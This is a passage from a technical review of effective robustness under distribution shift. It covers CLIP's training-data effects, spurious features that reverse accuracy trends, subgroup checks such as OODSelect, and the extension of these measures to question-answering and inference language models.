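| ImageNet-R | +39.80, +7.49 | −4.45, +2.27 | +13.08, +7.40 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +38.92, −1.31 | +3.47, +7.50 | +16.84, +10.21 |
| ObjectNet | +6.94, −1.35 | −4.07, −2.26 | +1.52, +0.31 |

Adding the second test set removes about 80% of OpenCLIP's ρ on ImageNet-R and all of it on sketches and ObjectNet. This is the best evidence for Shi and colleagues' conclusion. The +7.49 that remains on ImageNet-R is several times the plane's average error on the fitted models. It could be real effective robustness or come from extrapolation, since OpenCLIP was trained on over 25 times as many web images as any LAION model in the fit.

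Adding the second test set does not always improve the prediction. For ordinary fine-tuned models, the average prediction error on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 4.78 to 7.50 points. On the same test set, ρ fell from +0.58 to −4.16 for models that another group trained with CLIP on YFCC. SLIP, which combines CLIP with SimCLR, kept some of its advantage on YFCC, where its average ρ fell from +10.56 to +3.19. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about SLIP or WiSE-FT, because SimCLR's altered images in SLIP and weight averaging in WiSE-FT make it unclear what the training distribution is.

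The second ID test set may also control for too much. Suppose broad web data teach a model to recognize objects in many styles, which raises its accuracy on both LAION images and ImageNet-R. Holding LAION accuracy constant then removes the benefit that a developer hoped to get from broad data. LAION contains many drawings and paintings, so its test set probably does too. Part of the increase in R² on ImageNet-R may therefore come from using a test set that includes renditions to predict accuracy on renditions.

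Which version to use depends on the decision. A developer choosing training data wants to know how the data affect accuracy under shift, including any effect that also shows up on web images. Multi-ID effective robustness does not help with this, so the developer should compare OOD accuracies directly, along with ρ against a stated ID test set. Someone who claims a training method adds robustness should control for the data, either with the plane or, better, by training both methods on the same images.

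Shi and colleagues recommend using both versions for models trained on a single dataset, because the two can rank models differently. Among their LAION models, the rank correlation between ρ computed with the LAION test set alone and ρ computed with both test sets was 0.65 on ImageNet-R but −0.49 on ImageNetV2. The negative correlation may be mostly noise, because the fitted LAION models differ very little in ρ on ImageNetV2.

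### Unknown training data

The plane also requires an ID test set for every training distribution, and researchers cannot make one if the training data are secret. OpenAI never released the original CLIP's training images. Nguyen and colleagues list ALIGN, BASIC, Flamingo and Florence among the other image-text models with private training sets. If researchers can run such a model, they can calculate its ordinary ρ but not its multi-ID ρ. They also cannot tell how much of a positive ρ comes from training images that resemble the test set.

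Even with public training data, Shi and colleagues have to assume that the ID test sets are much closer to each other than to the OOD test set. This is plausible for ImageNet, YFCC and LAION, but it would be false if, say, one training set contained photographs and another contained medical scans. Each additional training distribution also requires another test set and many more trained models.

### Is the OOD test set still OOD?

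The vertical axis has a similar problem. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are shifted relative to ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. But web collections contain many sketches, cartoons and tattoos, so a web-trained model may do well on these test sets simply because its training data included such pictures.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched training data for near duplicates of test images. LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for the ImageNet training set. The pattern was reversed for ImageNet's own test images, with 0.14% having near duplicates in LAION and 2.67% in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data, correctly classifying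 69% of those with a near copy in LAION and 35% of those with nothing similar.

That correlation does not show that the similar images cause CLIP's advantage, so the team retrained CLIP without them. They started with a deduplicated version of LAION, which has about 200 million images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, measured by the cosine similarity of CLIP representations, and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. This left no test image with a closer match in the training data than ImageNet models had. They also added ImageNet's training images to the dataset.

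Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. After pruning, the model scored 68.3% on ImageNet. The line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on sketches at that score, so the model's ρ was still about +31 points, compared with roughly +36 before pruning. Pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, from 72.9% to 69.5%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

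But their method left many renditions in the data. It might delete a sketch of a dog that resembled a test image but keep sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style in a follow-up study from the same laboratory, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, and reached a different conclusion. They labeled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the images kept fine texture, then trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to the rest. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions. In the set that the earlier study had pruned for six test sets at once, the share was still at least 6.4%.

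They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier identified as natural with high confidence. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives average accuracies on the cleaned test sets for models trained on 57 million images each.

| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
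| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on photographs. Effective robustness followed a similar pattern. The model trained on natural images had about the same ρ as ordinary LAION models on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but a much lower ρ on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The 2024 study concludes that such models generalize to new styles about as poorly as ImageNet-trained ones.

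The two studies suggest that CLIP needs to train on renditions in general, but not on near copies of the test images. Natural images help somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The largest of these training sets had 57 million images, far fewer than the biggest web datasets, but the relative loss on renditions was nearly constant from 4 million images upward.

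A user who only needs to classify sketches need not care whether a model's accuracy comes from training on sketches or from a more general ability. The distinction matters when predicting how the model will handle a style that is missing from its training data. A ρ of +30 on ImageNet-Sketch gives little reason to expect the same advantage on thermal images, for instance.

New benchmarks are meant to restore a real distribution shift. *LAION-C* (2025) is a test set designed to be out of distribution for web-trained models. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) instead divides existing test sets by how closely a pre-trained image-text model already matches each picture to its label. Poorly matched images form an "out-of-pretraining" subset. Images with the very lowest match scores need some care, because most of their labels turned out to be wrong.

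### Recent evidence on data, language and architecture

In 2025, *Beyond Accuracy* reopened the question of whether language itself improves robustness. Vision-language models (those trained on images with text) dominate its ranking by OOD accuracy. The best of them reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best model trained on a similarly large set of images without text. The paper infers that something beyond dataset size, probably language, improves robustness.

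This comparison is much less controlled than that of Fang and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. The models trained on different images. The best image-only model, a version of DINOv2, used 142 million, while the vision-language models near the top of the list used between 400 million and about 2 billion, among those whose dataset names give a size. DINOv2 also had a final layer trained on ImageNet, a step that lowers CLIP's accuracy on renditions. All five OOD test sets involve changes of style, such as sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings, for which the share of renditions in the training data matters most. The figures 0.87 and 0.79 are raw accuracies, not values of ρ.

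Vision-language models have a real and useful advantage on these test sets, but its cause remains uncertain. Fang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about the cause because they hold the images fixed, though they cover only small datasets. A much stronger test would be to train an image-text model and an image-only model on the same several hundred million images and evaluate both without fine-tuning on ImageNet.

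Other recent results suggest that robustness depends on more than the training data. In *CNS-Bench*, a vision transformer pre-trained on the 21,000-class ImageNet was more robust than one trained only on the 1,000-class version, but perhaps only because the test images were less unfamiliar to it. Pre-training without labels also improved robustness in the benchmark, and this gain is harder to attribute to the data because the images and network size were the same. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that CLIP models trained on carefully filtered web data relied less on image backgrounds. With the data fixed, a network that divides images into smaller patches also relied less on backgrounds.

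*CLIMP* (2026) makes the strongest claim that architecture improves robustness. It replaces CLIP's transformer image network with Mamba, a design that processes an image as a sequence, and trains on 12 million captioned images. The best version averaged 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points above the best transformer baseline. The paper also reports that CLIMP beats a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data, but the score it quotes for that model is 42.3%, well above CLIMP's average, so the claim must rest on a narrower comparison. These are raw accuracies, so the 2.0-point gain could reflect a generally better network rather than greater effective robustness.

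## Finding failures that a good average trend hides

On most of the natural shifts described so far, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. Since 2022, several critics have suggested that this is because the usual OOD test sets seldom contain the changes that would stop spurious features from predicting the label. If so, a tight linear trend would suggest that the tests are undemanding, and would not be evidence that the models are robust or that ordinary training seldom relies on spurious features.

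### How a spurious feature turns the trend downward

*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of photographs in which cows mostly stand on grass and camels mostly stand on sand. A model trained on them may mistake any animal on grass for a cow. The article also describes a medical model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs partly by the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model is most likely to miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

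An invented example shows the effect on a scatter plot. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and the background matches the animal in 90% of the ID photographs. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape has an 80% chance of being right on any photograph. Other classifiers use the background for a share q of the photographs and the shape for the rest, so their ID accuracy is 0.8 + 0.1q. If the background matches the animal in a share r of the OOD photographs, their OOD accuracy is 0.8 + (r − 0.8)q.

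| Images judged by background (%) | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy, r = 85% | OOD accuracy, r = 50% | OOD accuracy, r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 85 | 82.5 | 65 | 45 |
| 100 | 90 | 85 | 50 | 10 |

With r = 85%, the line slopes upward even though the best classifier on it ignores the animal completely. The slope becomes negative once r falls below 80%, the accuracy of the shape. The background therefore only has to become less reliable than the shape for the slope to change sign, even if it isn't misleading.

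Effective robustness doesn't help in this example. The classifiers all lie exactly on their line, so each has a ρ of zero, even in the last column, where OOD accuracy ranges from 10% to 80%.

### Downward trends on real data

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such trends on Camelyon17, the tumor dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found only scatter. They took ten copies of one network, each pre-trained with a different random seed, and retrained only the final layer. They retrained each copy with ten seeds and for ten training lengths, from one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained a larger group with a penalty that pushes classifiers trained together to rely on different features.

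For most of the ten networks, training the final layer longer raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The ordinary models differ so little in ID accuracy that some of these trends are visible only on enlarged plots. The deliberately varied models cover a wider range of ID accuracy, and their OOD accuracy clearly rises with ID accuracy up to a point and then falls.

The team then redrew the plot as an earlier study might have done, showing all ten networks together but only the models trained for ten epochs. The points formed a vertical band, and the downward trends were no longer visible.

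Choosing models by ID accuracy has much the same effect. Many studies keep only the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy from each run. When OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, this discards the models with the best OOD accuracy. The remaining models have nearly equal ID accuracy, so no trend can appear. The discarded models would have had a high ρ relative to an upward-sloping baseline, but these studies compute ρ only for the checkpoints they keep.

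Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of five further datasets, including waterbirds, which has images of birds against land or water. This time they used standard training methods and plotted every epoch. They also found more cases in the literature, including CIFAR-10-Neg, a subset of CINIC-10 on which classifiers with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy do worse.

They do not estimate how common such cases are. Methods that use additional knowledge about Camelyon17 exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit of the task.

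### Memorizing wrong labels

Errors in the training labels can also cause a downward trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The trend was positive without the noise. It was also positive, though weaker, when early stopping, stronger regularization or a narrower network prevented a perfect fit. On colored digits, the trend was similarly positive at low noise and negative at high noise.

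Their theorem explains this for linear classifiers. Some features carry the signal, and the rest are nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. The shift displaces only the nuisance features. Let m be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each of those m weights has a size between t and M.
- The average displacement works against the weights. It lowers the classifier's score by at least g times the sum of the weights' sizes.
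- No example has a positive score above t·g·m, so no positive prediction is too secure to overturn.

An example that the classifier labels positive then changes to negative under the shift with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = m·(tg − C/m)² / (2σ²M²).

C is the largest positive score before the shift, and σ measures the spread of the displacements. With invented values of t = 0.1, M = 0.2, g = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, at least 6% of predictions are guaranteed to reverse with 50 nuisance features, at least 68% with 100, and over 99.9% with 400.

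Label noise tends to increase m. The signal features point to the true label, so a classifier has to use other features to memorize a wrong one. A larger noisy training set has more wrong labels to memorize. In a linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when the labels were noisy.

The second condition is the more doubtful one in practice. In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, the shift has a random direction and is almost perpendicular to the weights, so g would be close to zero or negative. A noise probability of 0.5 is also extreme, so the experiments show that noise can reverse a trend, but not that it often does so at ordinary levels.

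### Benchmarks that do not test for spurious features

If only some shifts expose spurious features, it matters whether standard benchmarks include those shifts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by three of the same authors, describes one such condition, which is that the correlation between the spurious features and the label must reverse, or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the cow and camel example, the r = 10% column is a simple case of a reversed correlation, and the r = 50%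 column is a simple case of a weakened signal.

The 2025 paper calls a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but contains no shift that makes them harmful. On such a benchmark, a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well. According to Stanford HAI, the team examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used benchmark suites, and also found spurious correlations in a collection of comments from news sites. Most of the datasets they audited show accuracy on the line. For new benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that may change an established correlation.

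A linear trend is evidence that the shift does not expose spurious features, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the shift exposes them. Having too few tissue slides, or filtering images against one network as in ImageNet-A, can also spoil a linear trend.

Whether a test is misspecified also depends on its purpose. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to find out whether progress on ImageNet carries over to new photographs, and a linear trend between accuracy on the two datasets is a good answer to that question. But the trend cannot support the claim that the models ignore spurious features.

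### OODSelect

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy may tend to do better on a shifted test set overall but worse on many of the examples in it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for such examples with a method called OODSelect.

1. Train many different models on the ID data and compute the probit of each model's ID accuracy.
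2. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly.
3. Give every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, and compute each model's weighted OOD accuracy, again on the probit scale.
4. Choose a subset size S, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize the correlation between the two accuracies plus a penalty, λ(S − sum of the weights)². The penalty keeps the total weight close to S.
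5. Keep the examples whose weights end up near 1.

The team used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They learned the weights from 60% of the models and used another 20% to choose among the resulting selections. They reported correlations for the remaining 20%, so the negative trend has to hold for models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset tried with a correlation below −0.3 (for VLCS, the second largest). The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less than they affect the ordinary correlation. The last two columns give the ordinary correlation for subsets of the same size, made up of either random examples or the examples that the most models got wrong.

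| OOD data | Subset size (share) | Correlation | Rank correlation | Random examples | Hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
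| VLCS (objects, from another photo collection) | 750 (28%) | −0.40 | −0.50 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| Terra Incognita (animals, at a new camera) | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |

Smaller subsets can have much stronger negative correlations, such as −0.99 for 30,000 X-rays. On PACS, where the OOD images are sketches, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 had only 250 of the 3,929 images, so hidden reversals are more common in some datasets than in others.

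Hospital 5 is a weak case. Its rank correlation is positive, so a minority of outlying models probably produces the negative value in the next column. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, which is true for the X-rays and the comments but not for this hospital.

Comparing OODSelect's picks with the hardest examples tests whether difficulty alone explains the reversed correlation. Images that nearly every model gets wrong cannot separate good models from bad ones, so their correlation should be near zero. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays it is 0.00, compared with −0.93 for the 1,000 that OODSelect picked. The control is less clean at other sizes. The 7,500 hardest X-rays have a correlation of −0.44, so difficulty may explain some of the milder reversals, but it can hardly explain the −0.98 that OODSelect reached with the same number.

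On the X-rays, the reversal weakened but persisted when the models used for the search and those used for the test came from different architecture families. Separately selected subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance.

### What the selected examples have in common

At the Terra Incognita camera, OODSelect tended to pick infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats and to leave out centered bobcats in daylight. In the X-rays, a group of less common conditions of the lining around the lungs appears in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. The share of X-rays with no finding is almost the same in both (39% and 38%), so a different mix of the two labels cannot explain the reversal. But a seven-point difference in one group of conditions is a modest clue to what goes wrong in 55,000 images, and most of the datasets have no such information. Automatic descriptions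 by language and vision models were unreliable.

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern without any spurious feature. In a task with two classes, a better model's predictions match wrong labels less often. If a share e of a subset has wrong labels and the model's errors are unrelated to which labels are wrong, a model that is truly right with probability a will score e + a(1 − 2e). This score falls as a rises only if e is more than one half. More than 27,500 of the 55,000 X-rays would have to be mislabeled, which is hard to believe even if hospitals apply somewhat different labeling rules. More than half the labels could plausibly be wrong in a subset of a hundred images.

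OODSelect is also validated only on held-out models, not held-out images, and it produces a list of examples instead of a rule. To confirm that partly hidden bobcats are the problem, someone would have to collect new pictures of them and check whether the trend is still negative.

### When the average is the right target

One objection is that nobody will deploy a model on a subset chosen because more accurate models do worse on it. If future data resemble the whole OOD test set and all errors are equally harmful, the model with the highest average accuracy on that set does the least harm. The correlation across the full set is still real even if part of the set shows the opposite one. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of aggregation, but in the published abstract they write only that it "can be", which fits the evidence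 better.

Features that do not cause the label can also improve predictions. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) found in a simulation that a linear model using all the features predicted better than one using only the causal feature when the non-causal features kept their relation to the label, but worse when that relation reversed. The paper adds that such changes are minimal in the datasets Nastl and Hardt examined in 2024.

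Average accuracy is a poor target when errors fall mainly on one group, or when the mix of cases may change. Salaudeen and colleagues point to associations, such as the one between occupation and gender, that may hold in both the training and test data because both come from the same society. A model that uses such an association then gets a higher average OOD accuracy but gives worse results for people who don't fit it.

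Effective robustness can also hide failures because it is computed from average accuracy. As an invented example, suppose a subgroup makes up a quarter of the OOD test set.

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Accuracy on other OOD cases (%) | Accuracy on the subgroup (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy predicted by the baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 78 | 62 | 74 | 74 |
| New | 90 | 90 | 54 | 81 | 80 |

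The new model has a ρ of +1 and a τ of +7, so it passes both of Taori and colleagues' tests, yet it makes more errors on the subgroup. Fitting a separate baseline to the subgroup may not reveal this, because if ordinary models show the same decline in subgroup accuracy, from 62% to 54%, the new model's subgroup ρ is zero. Its subgroup τ of −8 does reveal the harm.

### Provenance shift

The mix of cases often changes when data come from several sources. In a provenance shift, the relation between the source and the label changes after training. For example, a clinic may contribute mostly notes about patients with drug problems during training, and notes about all its patients afterward. A model that has learned to associate the clinic's writing style with drug problems will then predict them too often.

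*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with three collections of text: notes that may mention drug abuse, hospital records for predicting death, and hate speech. In training, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other had the positive label. The OOD test set reversed these shares. Each label and each source still made up half of the texts, so only the relation between label and source changed.

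Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Across five training runs per dataset, ID worst-group accuracy did not predict OOD worst-group accuracy. Five runs with the same settings cover too narrow a range to rule out a linear trend, but they show that runs that perform similarly on ID data can differ a good deal under shift.

The strength of the shift was a much better predictor. Tan and colleagues define α as the rate of positive labels in one source divided by the rate in the other. When they varied log α in the test data, it predicted worst-group accuracy with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97. Part of this relation is arithmetic, because the model stays fixed and α only changes how often each combination of source and label appears. The relation is still useful to a developer who can monitor α after deployment.

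The simplest remedy, discarding training examples until source and label were unrelated, worked best. It raised average OOD worst-group accuracy from 57% to 65%, while more elaborate methods for learning stable features mostly scored between 56% and 60%. The study covers only two sources, two labels and one training value of α.

### A procedure for checking subgroups

Someone who reports ρ can look for hidden failures with the following steps, which combine the advice of these critics with ordinary statistical care.

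1. List the groups that matter before looking at the results. Use whatever records exist, such as hospital, camera, lighting or patient condition, and divide each group by label.
2. Plot accuracy in each group against ID accuracy for the baseline models. Include checkpoints from throughout training, and plot the epochs of each run separately as well as together.
3. For the new model, report accuracy and τ in every group beside the overall ρ. Give the number of examples, because with 100 of them the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 50% is about ten points either way.
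4. Resample the test data so that a suspected cue becomes less predictive of the label, then unrelated to it, then misleading. Keep the overall shares of the labels and of the cue fixed. A steep fall in accuracy means that the model depends on the cue.
5. If there are no records to define groups, use the subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues have published, or run OODSelect with enough models to hold some architecture families out entirely.
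6. Have people check the labels in any subset found this way and describe what its examples share, then test that description on newly collected examples.

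## Applying the measure to language models

The formula for ρ works for any task where each model has an ID score and an OOD score. With language models, it is often unclear what those scores should be. A language model writes text instead of picking from a fixed list of classes, may have trained on much of the public web, and often works from written instructions (a prompt) alone.

### What has to be redefined

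The first large studies used question answering, in which a model reads a passage and finds the words that answer a question. They usually used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, as the in-distribution dataset. Its questions are about Wikipedia paragraphs. Accuracy is too strict because an answer can be partly right. Exact match counts only answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. If the reference is "Robert F. Kennedy" and the model answers "Kennedy", precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5, while exact match is 0.

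The Clopper-Pearson interval is for proportions, such as the share of answers that are correct, so it doesn't apply to an average F1 score. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) used Student's t-intervals instead, which averaged ±0.6 points on a test set of about 8,000 questions. The choice of metric can also greatly change the measured drop. In that study, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 on newspaper articles but 40 points of exact match.

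With prompted models, ρ can drop just because a shift changes which answer a model favors, unless the scoring corrects for that preference. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nouns were deleted from MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same one of the three answers for 87% of the items. By raw accuracy, it kept 22% of its above-chance performance. With each answer's average score subtracted, which removes a constant preference for one answer, it kept 49%.

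As with zero-shot CLIP, a prompted model's score on the usual ID test set is a proxy for true ID accuracy. Outsiders often can't check whether the model's pre-training data included questions from the ID or OOD test. Leaked ID questions raise the ID score and lower ρ, while leaked OOD questions raise ρ.

Evaluators also have to choose which models to fit the baseline to. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, used fully fine-tuned models, so a prompted model's ρ is the difference between its accuracy under shift and the accuracy expected of a fully fine-tuned model with the same in-distribution accuracy. To compare prompted models with one another, it makes more sense to fit the baseline to models that all received the same prompt.

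### New test sets for SQuAD

Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's original procedure on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Only the source of the text changed, so differences in how the questions were written are unlikely to explain the results. They tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

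| New test set | Slope | R² | Models' average drop (F1) | People's drop (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The close match on new Wikipedia articles is good evidence that years of competition had not overfitted the models to the old test questions. People's scores fell about as much on the new Wikipedia articles as on Reddit and Amazon, so the change of source hardly affected them. XLNet matched the human average of 95.1 on SQuAD but scored 81.7 on Amazon reviews, where people scored 92.1. Because their ID scores are equal, ρ is 10.4 points higher for people than for XLNet, whatever the baseline.

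The fits use raw F1 scores. Probit scaling raised R² from 0.89 to 0.94 on the Amazon set, but individual models still deviated from the fit. For example, the variant XLNet-123 scored 94.9 on SQuAD and 85.7 on Amazon reviews, which puts its effective robustness (ρ) about 4 points above XLNet's.

Training on more datasets helped some models. Miller and colleagues also tested models from a 2019 competition that had trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best, Delphi, was well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many others showed little or no improvement.

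### Prompted and fine-tuned models

Awadalla and colleagues extended the comparison to over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They again used SQuAD as the ID set and averaged F1 over 15 OOD sets, including the four from 2020 and others based on school exams, trivia and medical articles.

Among fully fine-tuned models, neither architecture nor size clearly affected ρ. Two training methods designed for robustness, RXF and FreeLB, didn't noticeably improve it, and neither did methods that update only a small share of the weights.

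Prompted models were well above this baseline, whether they were given only the passage and the question (zero-shot) or also one or four solved SQuAD examples (in-context learning). Despite its higher ρ, the best in-context model had about the same average OOD score as the best fine-tuned model, and its SQuAD score was more than 10 points lower.

Among models fine-tuned on only a few examples, those given a new output layer to mark where the answer starts and ends stayed near the baseline, while those that kept their original output layer and generated the answer as text were above it. For the GPT models that generated answers as text, ρ fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, while SQuAD scores improved. CLIP's ρ on ImageNetV2 fell similarly when it trained on more ImageNet examples.

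Part of the prompted models' advantage may come from their lower ID scores. Fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model the usual form of SQuAD's answers, such as their length. A prompted model that gives a correct but longer answer loses F1 on SQuAD, which lowers its predicted OOD score. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) raises the related concern that base models may do badly on reasoning tests because they are unfamiliar with the task rather than unable to reason.

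Results on some of the 15 test sets also differ from the average. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with Google search results, zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage, apart from two large ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B. The in-context runs cut every test passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have removed some answers from long passages. On DROP, scores rose quickly only once SQuAD F1 had passed about 70, so a single straight line would fit many models poorly.

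### Do different language models share a line?

A baseline from fine-tuned models requires labelled out-of-distribution data, unless agreement between models can substitute for accuracy. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested whether this works when all the models are lightly fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained network. Such copies may make nearly the same errors and so agree too often on shifted data.

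The copies differed in one of three ways: the random starting point of the final layer, the order of the training data, or which random 10% of the data was used. The table gives the average error of the predicted OOD scores, as a percentage of the true score.

| What differed between copies | CIFAR-10, corrupted | SQuAD to Amazon | SQuAD to Reddit | MNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the final layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
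| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only random final layers reliably gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. The other two methods gave agreement lines that were too close to the diagonal and tended to predict OOD scores that were too high, so using them as baselines would underestimate ρ. Even the best row has errors of several percent, which are too large for judging a small ρ. The method also failed for zero-shot checkpoints, so prompted models still need labelled data.

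Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. On question answering and text classification, all of the models lay on one accuracy line, although they had different pre-training data. Image models pre-trained on different data often fall on separate lines. The team suspects that the text collections used for pre-training resemble one another more than image collections do.

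The result does not seem to extend to models without fine-tuning. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, fitted trends to more than 6,000 checkpoints, using loss instead of accuracy. Loss is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. They had no true pairs of ID and OOD data, so they compared losses on general web text with losses on test questions, and fitted a curve of the form

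L_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

Here L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses the model could reach on them, and K and κ are fitted. Subtracting E_x and E_y from the losses and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope κ.

Changing the pre-training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset moved it slightly. Changing the model size had little or no effect, and the same was true of replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Fine-tuning on a shared task may bring models back to one line, as it did for ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but neither study tests this directly.

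Loss has a practical advantage over accuracy for weak models. Mamba's accuracy never rose above chance on one set of science questions, but its loss on them still followed the curve. Residuals from such a curve have the opposite sign to ρ, because a model with lower loss than the curve predicts is doing better than expected.

### From one OOD test set to another

Most claims about robustness rest on one OOD test set or on an average over several. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model that does better than expected on one OOD set also tends to do so on another. They fine-tuned four OPT models and three OLMo2 models on 32, 64 or 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, a similar inference dataset. They tested each model on the ID set and seven OOD sets at several points during each run.

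Rising ID accuracy can raise all the OOD scores together, so the team used partial correlations. For each OOD set, they used checkpoints from three training runs to fit a smooth curve predicting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. They then correlated the residuals on one set with those on another.

Suppose three checkpoints score 62, 65 and 71% on set A, where the curve predicts 60, 66 and 72% from their ID accuracy. On set B they score 52, 63 and 71%, and the curve predicts 55, 62 and 69%. The raw scores on the two sets have a correlation of +0.96. But the residuals are +2, −1 and −1 points on A and −3, +1 and +2 on B, and their correlation is −0.98. The first checkpoint has the highest effective robustness on A and the lowest on B.

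Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the real partial correlations. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger with model size, and training on MNLI rather than SNLI made little difference.

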